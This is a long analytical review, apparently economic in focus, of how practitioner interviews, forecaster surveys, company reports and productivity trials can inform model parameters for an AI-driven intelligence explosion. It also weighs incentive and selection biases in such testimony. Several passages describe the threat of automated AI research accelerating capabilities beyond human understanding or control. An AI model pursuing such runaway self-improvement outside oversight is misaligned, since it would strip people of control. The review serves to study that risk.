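The two groups also differ in how much attention they give the question. Every participant at a leading company reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, and some said that senior managers encouraged these discussions. Several academics had given the subject little thought. A PhD student said that raising it at a university could give a researcher a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". Consistent with this, only 7.6 percent of respondents to the survey of published authors in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

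Participants offered three explanations for why company staff are more confident. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see new systems before the public does, and they remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. The companies also depend on investors, which rewards bold promises, whereas academic reviewers reward criticism. For an economist, the staff's answers deserve more weight if their confidence comes from what they have seen, but less if it comes from who joins and who pays them. All three explanations are probably partly true, and interviews alone cannot separate them.

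The evidence for the divide is also thin. It comes from seven current company researchers and nine academics, five of whom were PhD students, so differences in seniority may explain some of the divide. Grace and colleagues' survey did not find a similar divide between industry and academia. Researchers in both gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, though that survey covered firms of every kind and asked a different question.

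Some participants thought views also differed by region. A Chinese professor said that people on the social network Weibo mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about products. Participants with European backgrounds described similar scepticism. These impressions come from a handful of people, and Field and colleagues call them speculative.

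### Asking forecasters

METR surveyed people who specialise in forecasting instead of people who build AI. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR recruited eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The participants estimated how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if certain developments occurred.

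This design addresses a weakness of the interviews. Two people can agree on what AI systems will soon be able to do but disagree completely about what would follow, and conditional questions show where their disagreement lies. METR ran the study because experts were already drawing very different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's research abilities. With 18 participants, the study is better suited to finding disagreements than to measuring how common each view is.

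The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems in a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the problems. The test changes over time, so later sets may be harder, but the experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress.

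### What practitioners said in public in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories on the first day (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison has since put the figure at 1,324.

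The signatories made cautious claims about the feedback loop. In their letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* quotes their warning of "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 5 percent could have signed the letter.

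The letter is therefore good evidence that concern is widespread at some companies, but weak evidence about how likely an explosion is. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the first day's list, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three quarters of all the signatories came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The list includes chief scientists and many researchers, but also recruiters, salespeople and product managers, so it is not a count of AI researchers.

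Clark went further than the letter. In May, he estimated at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028, AI could build its own successor with no human involvement. He based this mainly on public benchmarks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

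Clark's essay also reports a test in which AI agents tried to improve small language models through further training. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions trained by human teams. Clark also concedes that it is not yet clear how much research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. His 60 percent figure is for automation alone, not for any acceleration that might follow.

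In September, Chan and colleagues published a paper written by both practitioners and economic modellers. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, the economist Anton Korinek, and Davidson and Eth, whose models appear throughout this literature. The 22 authors expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and think this may happen before AI automates most other kinds of work. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected nearly the reverse.

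Chan and colleagues write that automation could trigger an intelligence explosion, which is more careful than some of the coverage. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes at one point that self-improving models "will create" one, though he later adds that Chan and colleagues consider it far from certain. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they know of no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold progress back. They think AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

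Their most dramatic figure depends on two stated assumptions, that the returns to software research stay between about 1.2 and 1.9 and that nothing else slows progress. AI progress would then be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Those returns come from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, not from the practitioners' experience. The practitioners' involvement shows that well-informed people find the economic argument credible, but it adds no new measurements. An economist who adjusted a model to fit the paper's conclusions would partly be counting the same evidence twice. The 2026 statements also overlap because Clark and Pachocki both signed the July letter.

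### Researchers who reject the idea

Few of the researchers in these studies reject the loop outright. Besides the two participants who dismissed recursive self-improvement, Field and colleagues cite François Chollet, an AI researcher who called an intelligence explosion implausible in a 2017 essay. They group him with critics who argue that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would keep AI systems from rapidly moving beyond human understanding and control. Of the objections researchers raise, this one is closest to the economists' condition r < 1.

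One of the pessimists in Owen's interviews thought that learning to predict the next word of a text, as language models do, was far removed from finding the simple truth behind messy data, which both research and self-improvement require. If this objection were right, the loop would stall for lack of able automated researchers, whatever the value of r. The objection has become much less convincing for programming and mathematics, where language models have improved greatly since 2024, but it may still hold for choosing what to study.

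The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University accepts more of the argument but disputes its consequences. In a July 2026 keynote to a leading machine-learning conference, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that his own framework for predicting AI's effects might fail if self-improvement caused a sharp break with the past. But he sees no milestone inside a laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

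Narayanan argues that organisations change slowly. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around electricity and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects AI to require a similar reorganisation, which he thinks will take decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

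This argument is about the economy rather than what happens inside an AI company, so Clark's forecast for 2028 and Narayanan's prediction that adaptation will take decades could both be right.

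## Turning researchers' answers into model parameters

Clark's 60 percent is of little use to an economist building a growth model because it does not correspond to any one parameter. Narrower answers from the same people could be very useful, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets or what an extra researcher achieves. There is also no historical precedent, since no industry's product has taken over all the research used to improve it. Practitioners regularly face the choice that the models describe, when they have money left in the budget and must decide between hiring another researcher and renting more chips, and they later see some of the results.

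Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like to see a randomised trial of labour and compute, but suggest surveying managers as a cheaper substitute. They would also like interviews with laboratory staff about what AI systems do badly in research.

### What practitioners see and what they have to guess

A researcher knows how long jobs wait for chips and how often a bug ruins a run. A manager who has watched teams grow can judge what a second team would add next quarter. But nobody has worked in a laboratory with 900 times the labour, or in one whose workforce grows with every discovery. Researchers and managers who predict whether AI progress as a whole would accelerate must therefore extrapolate to such conditions, much as an economist would.

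| Question | Parameter it informs | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a project goes on waiting for experiments? | Weight on compute (γ) | Daily experience |
| What would a second team of the same size add? | Returns to extra labour | Experience of growing teams |
| What would twice the staff and twice the chips add? | Parallelisation penalty (λ) | Experience of growing companies |
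| How much more work does the same gain take than two years ago? | Diminishing returns (β) | Memory, over a few years |
| What would 900 times the labour add? | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Extrapolation |
| Would progress keep speeding up after full automation? | All of these combined | Extrapolation |

The question about diminishing returns may be the most neglected, since researchers rarely raise the subject. Suppose a team leader recalls that doubling the efficiency of training took 100 researcher-months two years ago and takes 200 now, and that efficiency has risen fourfold over that time. If adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, the effort needed for a doubling rises in proportion to A^β. Then 4^β = 2, so β is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but a company with good records could check the real ones.

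The wording of a survey question affects which parameter the answers measure. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was threefold for speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold for value. For example, a researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster, but this adds little value if the project hardly needs one. Growth models need the change in value, because R stands for useful research effort. METR suspects that people commonly think in terms of speed, so a loosely worded question about "productivity" will probably produce numbers that are too high.

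### Three questions for a manager

The survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose asks managers how much more progress they would make with

- twice the researchers and the same compute;
- twice the compute and the same researchers;
- twice as much of both.

Three answers are enough to work out three parameters, if the pace of progress equals R^λ and R follows the CES formula. Doubling both inputs doubles R, so the joint answer equals 2^λ. An answer of 2 means λ is one, and an answer of 1.62 means it is 0.7. Of researchers and compute, the input with the larger separate answer has the larger weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, comes from comparing the joint gain with the product of the separate gains. The two are equal when σ = 1. If the joint gain is larger, each input was limiting the other, so σ is below one.

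Take an invented manager who answers 1.33, 1.33 and 2. The separate gains are equal, so the weights are equal. Their product is about 1.77, less than the joint gain of 2, so labour and compute are complements. A σ of 0.5 fits, because doubling one input then gives

R = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × ½) ≈ 1.33

The method is simple, but σ is very sensitive to small differences in the answers. The next table, which also uses invented answers, keeps the joint answer at 2 and varies the two separate answers together.

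| Gain from doubling either input alone | Product of the two gains | σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.69 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 1.33 | 1.77 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.40 | 1.96 | 0.86 | 12 |
| 1.414 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 1.45 | 2.10 | 1.7 | about 200 |

The survey would measure λ and the weights better than σ, because doubling an input changes the mix of labour and compute too little to show how well one replaces the other. Few managers could say whether a second team would bring 33 or 45 percent more progress. Yet if the answer is 33 percent, 900 times the labour would only double research effort, and if it is 45 percent, the same increase would multiply effort 200-fold.

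Asking about larger changes gives more information about σ but takes people further from their experience. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reports an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. If progress were a simple power of compute, someone who worked 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of the compute would work 1.67 times as fast with ten times as much. The much smaller speedup of 1.18 times suggests that researchers' own time soon becomes the limit.

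With λ set to one, these two medians fit a σ of about 0.63 and a weight on compute of about 0.12. Unlimited labour would then raise research effort at most 38-fold. Equal weights at the same σ would lower the limit to a little over threefold, so the weight can matter as much as the elasticity. Six people are far too few to settle either number. Kokotajlo and Lifland also suspected that their work needed less compute than research at leading companies, and lowered the 0.6 to 0.4.

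### What 900 times the labour implies

In Forethought's interviews, the researchers' estimates of how fast a company with 900 times the labour would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace. An economist can work backwards from these estimates to σ by assuming that the pace is proportional to research effort, that experimental compute stays fixed, and that labour and compute have equal weights in the CES formula. Twice the normal pace then implies a σ of 0.5, and 20 times the normal pace implies a σ of about 0.93.

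A simple power law is an alternative. If the pace equals L^a, where L is labour relative to today, then

a = ln(pace) ÷ ln(900)

which gives 0.10 for a pace of 2 and 0.44 for a pace of 20. The table adds the geometric average of the answers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 5. Its last column assumes that λ is one.

| Pace with 900 times the labour | σ, equal weights | Ceiling on research effort | Exponent on labour (a) | r needed for acceleration under the power law |
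|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.10 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 6 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.93 | about 10,000 | 0.44 | 2.3 |

The two formulas fit the same answers but have different implications. Under the CES formula, research effort has a ceiling, so acceleration must eventually end unless ideas get easier to find. At the low estimate, 900 times the labour brings the company almost to its ceiling. At the high estimate, effort could still rise about 500-fold, enough for a long burst of progress.

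The power law has no ceiling. If the automated workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(a−β), so progress accelerates if a is larger than β. When λ is one, r has to exceed 1/a for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's central value for r, 1.2, is well below 1/a in every row.

However, the interview answers already include any losses from researchers getting in each other's way. If those losses are large, labour's share of the remaining returns is higher, and the required r is λ/a instead of 1/a. With λ at 0.5, the top estimate requires an r of only about 1.1, below Davidson and Houlden's central value. The interviews included no question that would reveal λ, but the managers' survey would include one.

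The scenario creates another problem because it lets compute for experiments and training keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers were therefore estimating the pace of all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger computers. Davidson and Houlden assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that half of recent progress came from more compute. If that half continues unchanged, software has to supply the whole speed-up:

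software pace = 2 × (overall pace) − 1

The range of 2 to 20 becomes 3 to 39 for software alone. With equal weights, σ then lies between about 0.62 and 1.05. The researchers' answers haven't changed, but the top estimate has moved from complements to substitutes and no longer implies a ceiling.

### One scenario, five stories

The individual answers, which Forethought lists in an appendix, vary in more than size. The table converts them into multiples of the normal pace.

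| Researcher | One past project | Three years of progress | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 for ten years, 3 for thirty |
| 2 | 2–10 | | 3.3 for five years |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | | 20 for sixty years |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 for ten years |
| 5 | | 3 | 5–10 for ten years |

Researcher 4 expected the company to make three years of progress in about four months, but ten years of progress in three or four years. The pace would fall from ten times normal to roughly twice normal, as if the copies had used up the easy discoveries. Researchers 1 and 5 instead expected the speed-up to grow over time. The other two each gave an estimate for only one period, which is not enough to show a trend.

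These patterns may be the most useful part of the interviews, because they concern a question that the range of 2 to 20 doesn't answer. The interviewers didn't specify whether the copies would multiply or improve, so Researchers 1 and 5 may have imagined a feedback loop while Researcher 4 imagined a fixed workforce. Or all three may have imagined the same company and disagreed about β. A follow-up question about whether the copies improve would have distinguished these possibilities.

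Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless used the interviews to set a parameter in a forecast, the factor by which automated researchers as good as a company's best people would speed up software progress. They started from the average of 5, doubled it to exclude progress from larger computers, and multiplied by 2.5 because the interviews had described copies of ordinary employees instead of the best ones. This gave about 24.

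The factor of 2.5 is based on the answers of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at the company were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that moving from the present mix of staff to all-best staff would give half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

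A second calculation, based on the polls about compute, gave 26. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the agreement surprising and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 and have wide ranges, from 5 to 112 and from 8 to 139. A third calculation, which multiplied their own guesses for separate sources of speed-up, gave 417. They set it aside because it felt too high.

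The interviewed researchers had a similar difficulty with separate factors. When the interviewers asked about the gains from fixing bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones and using resources better, the answers multiplied to about 14 on average. When they asked directly about the overall pace, the average was 5. Researcher 3's factors multiply to between 400 and 20,000, compared with a direct estimate of 20. Most of these factors applied only to the experimental part of a project, and they overlap. For example, a company that already runs only small experiments saves less by removing bugs from them. Splitting a question into parts makes it easier to answer, but the answers can be multiplied only if the parts don't overlap.

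Better answers would not remove the uncertainty about which equations to use. The successor to this forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version did. Its creators attribute most of that shift to improvements in how they model the automation of AI research, and less to new evidence. They say only some of their parameter values rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

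### What budgets reveal

Companies also answer the managers' questions through their spending. If a company noticed that the last million dollars it spent on chips brought more progress than the last million it spent on researchers, it would shift money towards chips until both brought the same amount of progress. Economists can therefore treat an input's share of spending as its elasticity.

Few companies get this balance exactly right, partly because chip orders can take a long time to arrive and good researchers are hard to hire. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat spending shares more cautiously, as evidence of what a company *believes* extra staff or chips would add. A company has more reason than an interviewee to estimate this carefully, because it wastes money if it misjudges its needs.

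The managers who would fill in the survey also help set their companies' budgets, so the budgets are not independent of their answers. Comparing the two can still expose careless answers. For example, the hypothetical manager who expected equal gains from doubling researchers or doubling chips implied equal weights for the two. If that manager's company spends twice as much on chips as on researchers, the answer is wrong, the budget is wrong, or something is preventing the company from hiring.

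Spending shares describe small changes around the present mix, so economists cannot estimate σ from a single year's budget. They have to see how spending responds when prices change, and Whitfill and Wu found that even then the estimate depends on how an experiment is defined. The budgets themselves are also in doubt. According to the press report that Whitfill and Wu used, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The categories differ, but ratios of one to three and nine to one are hard to reconcile.

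Companies could easily clear this up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that they track compute's share of their research spending, which it considers relatively straightforward, and regularly survey their staff about what AI adds to each kind of research task. Regular surveys are more useful than single ones because they measure change, which economists need to estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research. If engineers always overstate their gains by half, every survey will get the level wrong, but the percentage change between surveys will still be right.

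### How other fields question experts

Engineers and scientists have long had to estimate quantities that they could not measure in time, such as the chance that part of a nuclear reactor fails or the speed at which an ice sheet will melt. One well-known procedure comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke:

1. The organisers divide the problem into separate quantities that somebody could in principle measure.
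2. Each expert gives a range for every quantity instead of a single number, usually one that the expert is 90 percent sure contains the truth.
3. The experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts do not.
4. The organisers score the experts. About nine in ten of an expert's ranges should contain the true value, and among experts who achieve this, narrower ranges are better.
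5. The organisers combine the ranges, giving more weight to experts with better scores.

Other procedures give discussion a larger role. In one developed in Sheffield, experts write down their judgements privately, then discuss why they differ and try to agree on a range that an impartial observer would accept.

None of the interviews with AI researchers used weights of this kind. An AI company could take calibration questions from its own records. It could ask researchers who had not seen the results to predict how much a finished experiment had reduced the cost of training, or how much faster a team had worked after getting twice the chips. Such questions would test the kind of judgement economists want to use.

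METR's pilot study of forecasters came closest to using a structured procedure. The organisers looked at how forecasts varied with participants' accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions, a weaker test than questions about AI research would be. They also defined their terms carefully. "Threefold acceleration" meant that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow proportionally as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

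The median AI expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When the organisers asked both groups to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 and 18 percent. This suggests that the two groups mostly agreed about how such systems would affect the pace of progress. Although the definition was careful, METR found signs that some participants had understood it differently.

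How economists combine researchers' answers can also change a model's prediction. Suppose r is 3, λ is 1, and two equally reliable researchers estimate the exponent on labour at 0.1 and 0.4. Progress then accelerates if r times the exponent exceeds 1. This product is 0.3 for the first researcher and 1.2 for the second. If an economist averages the exponents first, the exponent is 0.25 and the product is 0.75, so the model predicts no acceleration. Running the model once for each researcher instead gives a 50 percent chance of acceleration, which represents their disagreement much better.

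Economists could treat the combined answers as a prior, a starting estimate that they revise as data arrive. Suppose an economist takes the exponents from Forethought's interviews, 0.10 to 0.44, as a 90 percent range centred on 0.27, and a company's randomised trial then finds an exponent of 0.50. If the trial is as imprecise as the interviews, the revised estimate is halfway between them, about 0.39. If the trial's margin of error is half that of the interviews, the trial gets four times the weight and the estimate rises to 0.45. The starting range should probably be wider than the five answers suggest, because people from a few similar companies may share the same mistaken assumptions.

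If a trial doubled a team's staff, its results would quickly outweigh the interviews as evidence about the effect of doubling labour, but not about the effect of increasing it 900-fold. Researchers' answers would therefore influence the model most on increases in labour that they have the least experience with.

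## How far researchers' judgements can be trusted

People can also be wrong about work they do every day. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, from projects they had worked on for about five years. The tasks took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

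Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent. Tasks instead took 19 percent longer when the developers could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the speedup the developers believed they had.

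The slowdown is probably of little use for judging an AI company in late 2026. The developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict quality standards, fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before, and the models are now old. The developers' misjudgement is more worrying, because they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

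METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

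Suppose a developer has one issue that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, and ten others that take two hours each either way. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, or by 45 percent. If the developer withholds the 20-hour issue from the experiment, the experiment finds no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but cannot say by how much. The method that exposed the developers' mistake in 2025 had become much harder to use by the time AI could make a substantial difference to their work.

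This leaves economists relying heavily on self-reports. Technical workers in METR's survey of early 2026 estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If both groups overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, about 1.5, the true figures would be 0.9 to 1.3 for the technical workers and 2.7 for Anthropic staff.

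Nobody knows whether the error carries over to other people and better tools. If it does, it would affect Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that research productivity rises by 9 percent per index point. Their starting point comes from studies and their end point from a staff survey, so any exaggeration in the survey enters the estimate in full. A 2.7-fold gain would lower the strength of the feedback loop from 0.56 to about 0.40.

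METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions. It could inspect the finished work in only two cases, and was confident that both respondents had overstated their gains.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a worker who measures time perfectly can overstate the gain from AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making software changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a software change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. AI therefore raises the engineer's daily output from four documents and 0.8 software changes to four of each.

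| Work compared | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's old day | 8 | 4.8 | 1.7-fold |
| The engineer's new day | 24 | 8 | 3-fold |

If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times software changes, that value has risen 2.2-fold. Measuring the gain on the old day's tasks understates it by leaving out the benefit of shifting towards work that now takes less time, while using the new day's tasks overstates it because the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on those software changes without AI. METR suspects that people often have the new day's tasks in mind when asked about their productivity.

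The gap widens as AI makes more low-value work, like the dashboard in METR's survey, quick enough to be worth doing. In an analysis of records from coding agents, METR (2026) adds that people use AI mainly where they expect it to help, so a tenfold time saving on those tasks means a smaller saving over the whole day.

After accounting for the computing power that experiments need, Anthropic concluded that the fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview had less than doubled the pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress is proportional to a power of uplift, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by about 30 percent.

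Anthropic also followed up early claims by its staff that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed. Still, the exercise shows that companies can check this kind of testimony within weeks by going back to the people and records involved.

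### Who answers

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed about its survey responded. The response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts, and METR paid about 70 percent of participants. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. If enthusiasts were also more likely to answer, the survey overstates the typical gain. In METR's second experiment, enthusiasts stayed away, which biased the result in the opposite direction. Self-selection is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate, but the direction of the bias depends on what participants have to do.

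METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have corrected for the usual exaggeration. METR weakly favours this explanation, but the employees may also have corrected too much.

Field and colleagues' interviews have a related problem. They found seven of their 25 participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Most participants had therefore already shown an interest in the question or knew someone who had. Twenty of them, or 80 percent, named automated AI research as one of the most severe risks. Another 157 people were invited but did not take part, so the share among all 182 invited could be anywhere from 11 to 97 percent.

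This is a serious objection to quoting the 80 percent as the opinion of the field, but a weaker one to the reasons participants gave. The interviewers deliberately looked for people who disagreed, and a good argument about compute shortages is still good if the person making it volunteered.

Companies' internal surveys can be just as small. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and one said yes. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 27 percent. Four more respondents thought the model had an even chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model.

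Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings. But if a company holds them only with people who gave alarming answers, the number of alarming answers can only fall. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey of this type provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

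### What people gain from their answers

Employees of AI companies stand to gain if people believe their products will soon transform research. Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR examined its data, and investors will pay more for a company whose progress is speeding up. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed made this point about the industry in general.

Companies also have reasons to play down acceleration. A company that admits crossing a threshold like the one in Anthropic's safety policy invites demands for stronger safeguards. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported that its models' scores were improving 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It then argued that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, partly because it had interviewed the staff involved and traced the gains to human research.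 Outsiders could not check this because the details were confidential.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's next public judgement, from August. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A wish to impress investors would hardly explain why Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

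Some employees' statements also run against their own interests. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a company study of 132 engineers, one of whom felt like they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". KSL reports that in September 2026, about two months before the planned share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The July letter from AI companies' employees is another example.

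Such warnings are good evidence that people believe what they say, though they can also serve the speaker's interests. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and an engineer who owns shares in the company could lose a job and still be better off financially. More importantly, sincere people can be wrong. The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own speed, although they had no reason to lie about it.

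Academics face pressures too. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people at universities felt they could not discuss an intelligence explosion for fear of losing funding. A professor said academics think anyone who doesn't criticise doesn't know enough. An economist who discounts company researchers' views because of their incentives should also discount academic sceptics' views, though probably by less, since the academics have less money at stake.

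### Two questions that should have had one answer

Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on who answers it. In their 2023 survey of published AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

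An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. Yet the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Respondents may have pictured different things, since "task" suggests a laboratory test, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a plumber, with all the informal parts of the job. An economist who needs a date for full automation could use either answer, and the choice would change almost any forecast.

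The gap was even wider a year earlier, with dates of 2060 and 2164. Both forecasts then moved closer to the present, so respondents' views changed in a consistent direction even though the wording greatly affected the dates they gave.

Answers to questions about recent work seem less sensitive to wording. METR asked its respondents in three ways how much value they gained from AI. Two of the questions should have produced equivalent answers and, to METR's surprise, did not, but the medians for all three were between 1.4 and 2. A range of that size is inconvenient for an economist, but a difference of 69 years makes the answer nearly useless as a model input.

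### What a model-builder cannot see

A researcher who is excellent at training models may know little about how a whole field's progress depends on its inputs. Good showed a similar gap in understanding when he overlooked how much harder each later improvement might be.

Researchers have trouble noticing this difficulty when progress is steady. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, λ and β are both one, and AI contributes nothing to research. An employee sees efficiency triple every year and has no reason to think that ideas are getting harder to find. If the company then stopped adding people and chips, efficiency growth would fall to a third of its old rate by the time efficiency tripled again. The employee has never seen this because the company has never stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors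 have also needed ever more research effort to keep progress stable.

The same problem affects judgements about bottlenecks. If AI makes each member of a team twice as productive but the queue for chips gets longer, each person may correctly report that their own work goes faster, even though the laboratory as a whole gains much less. Averaging their answers in a survey will not reveal the delay caused by the queue.

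However, practitioners do consider bottlenecks, as both Forethought's interviewees and Anthropic did. The larger gap in researchers' testimony is diminishing returns, which they rarely mention unprompted.

### Economists under the same tests

Economists did no better on the question that METR tested most carefully. Before the results of the 2025 trial were known, Becker and colleagues described its design to economists and machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts. The economists, mostly academics and PhD students at leading universities, predicted that AI would cut working time by 39 percent. The machine-learning experts, who included staff at leading AI companies, predicted 38 percent. Both groups were less accurate than the developers themselves, who had predicted 24 percent.

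The trial covers one narrow question, so it cannot show which profession is better at predicting an intelligence explosion. But neither training in economics nor a job near the frontier helped much here, though knowing the particular work may have helped a little.

Economists who expect small effects on the wider economy have not yet been proved wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey supports caution about how fast AI will spread, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens inside an AI company.

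Forecasting studies have not settled whether to trust AI experts or superforecasters more. In METR's pilot study, the two groups gave different odds of a threefold acceleration, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated progress on a hard programming test.

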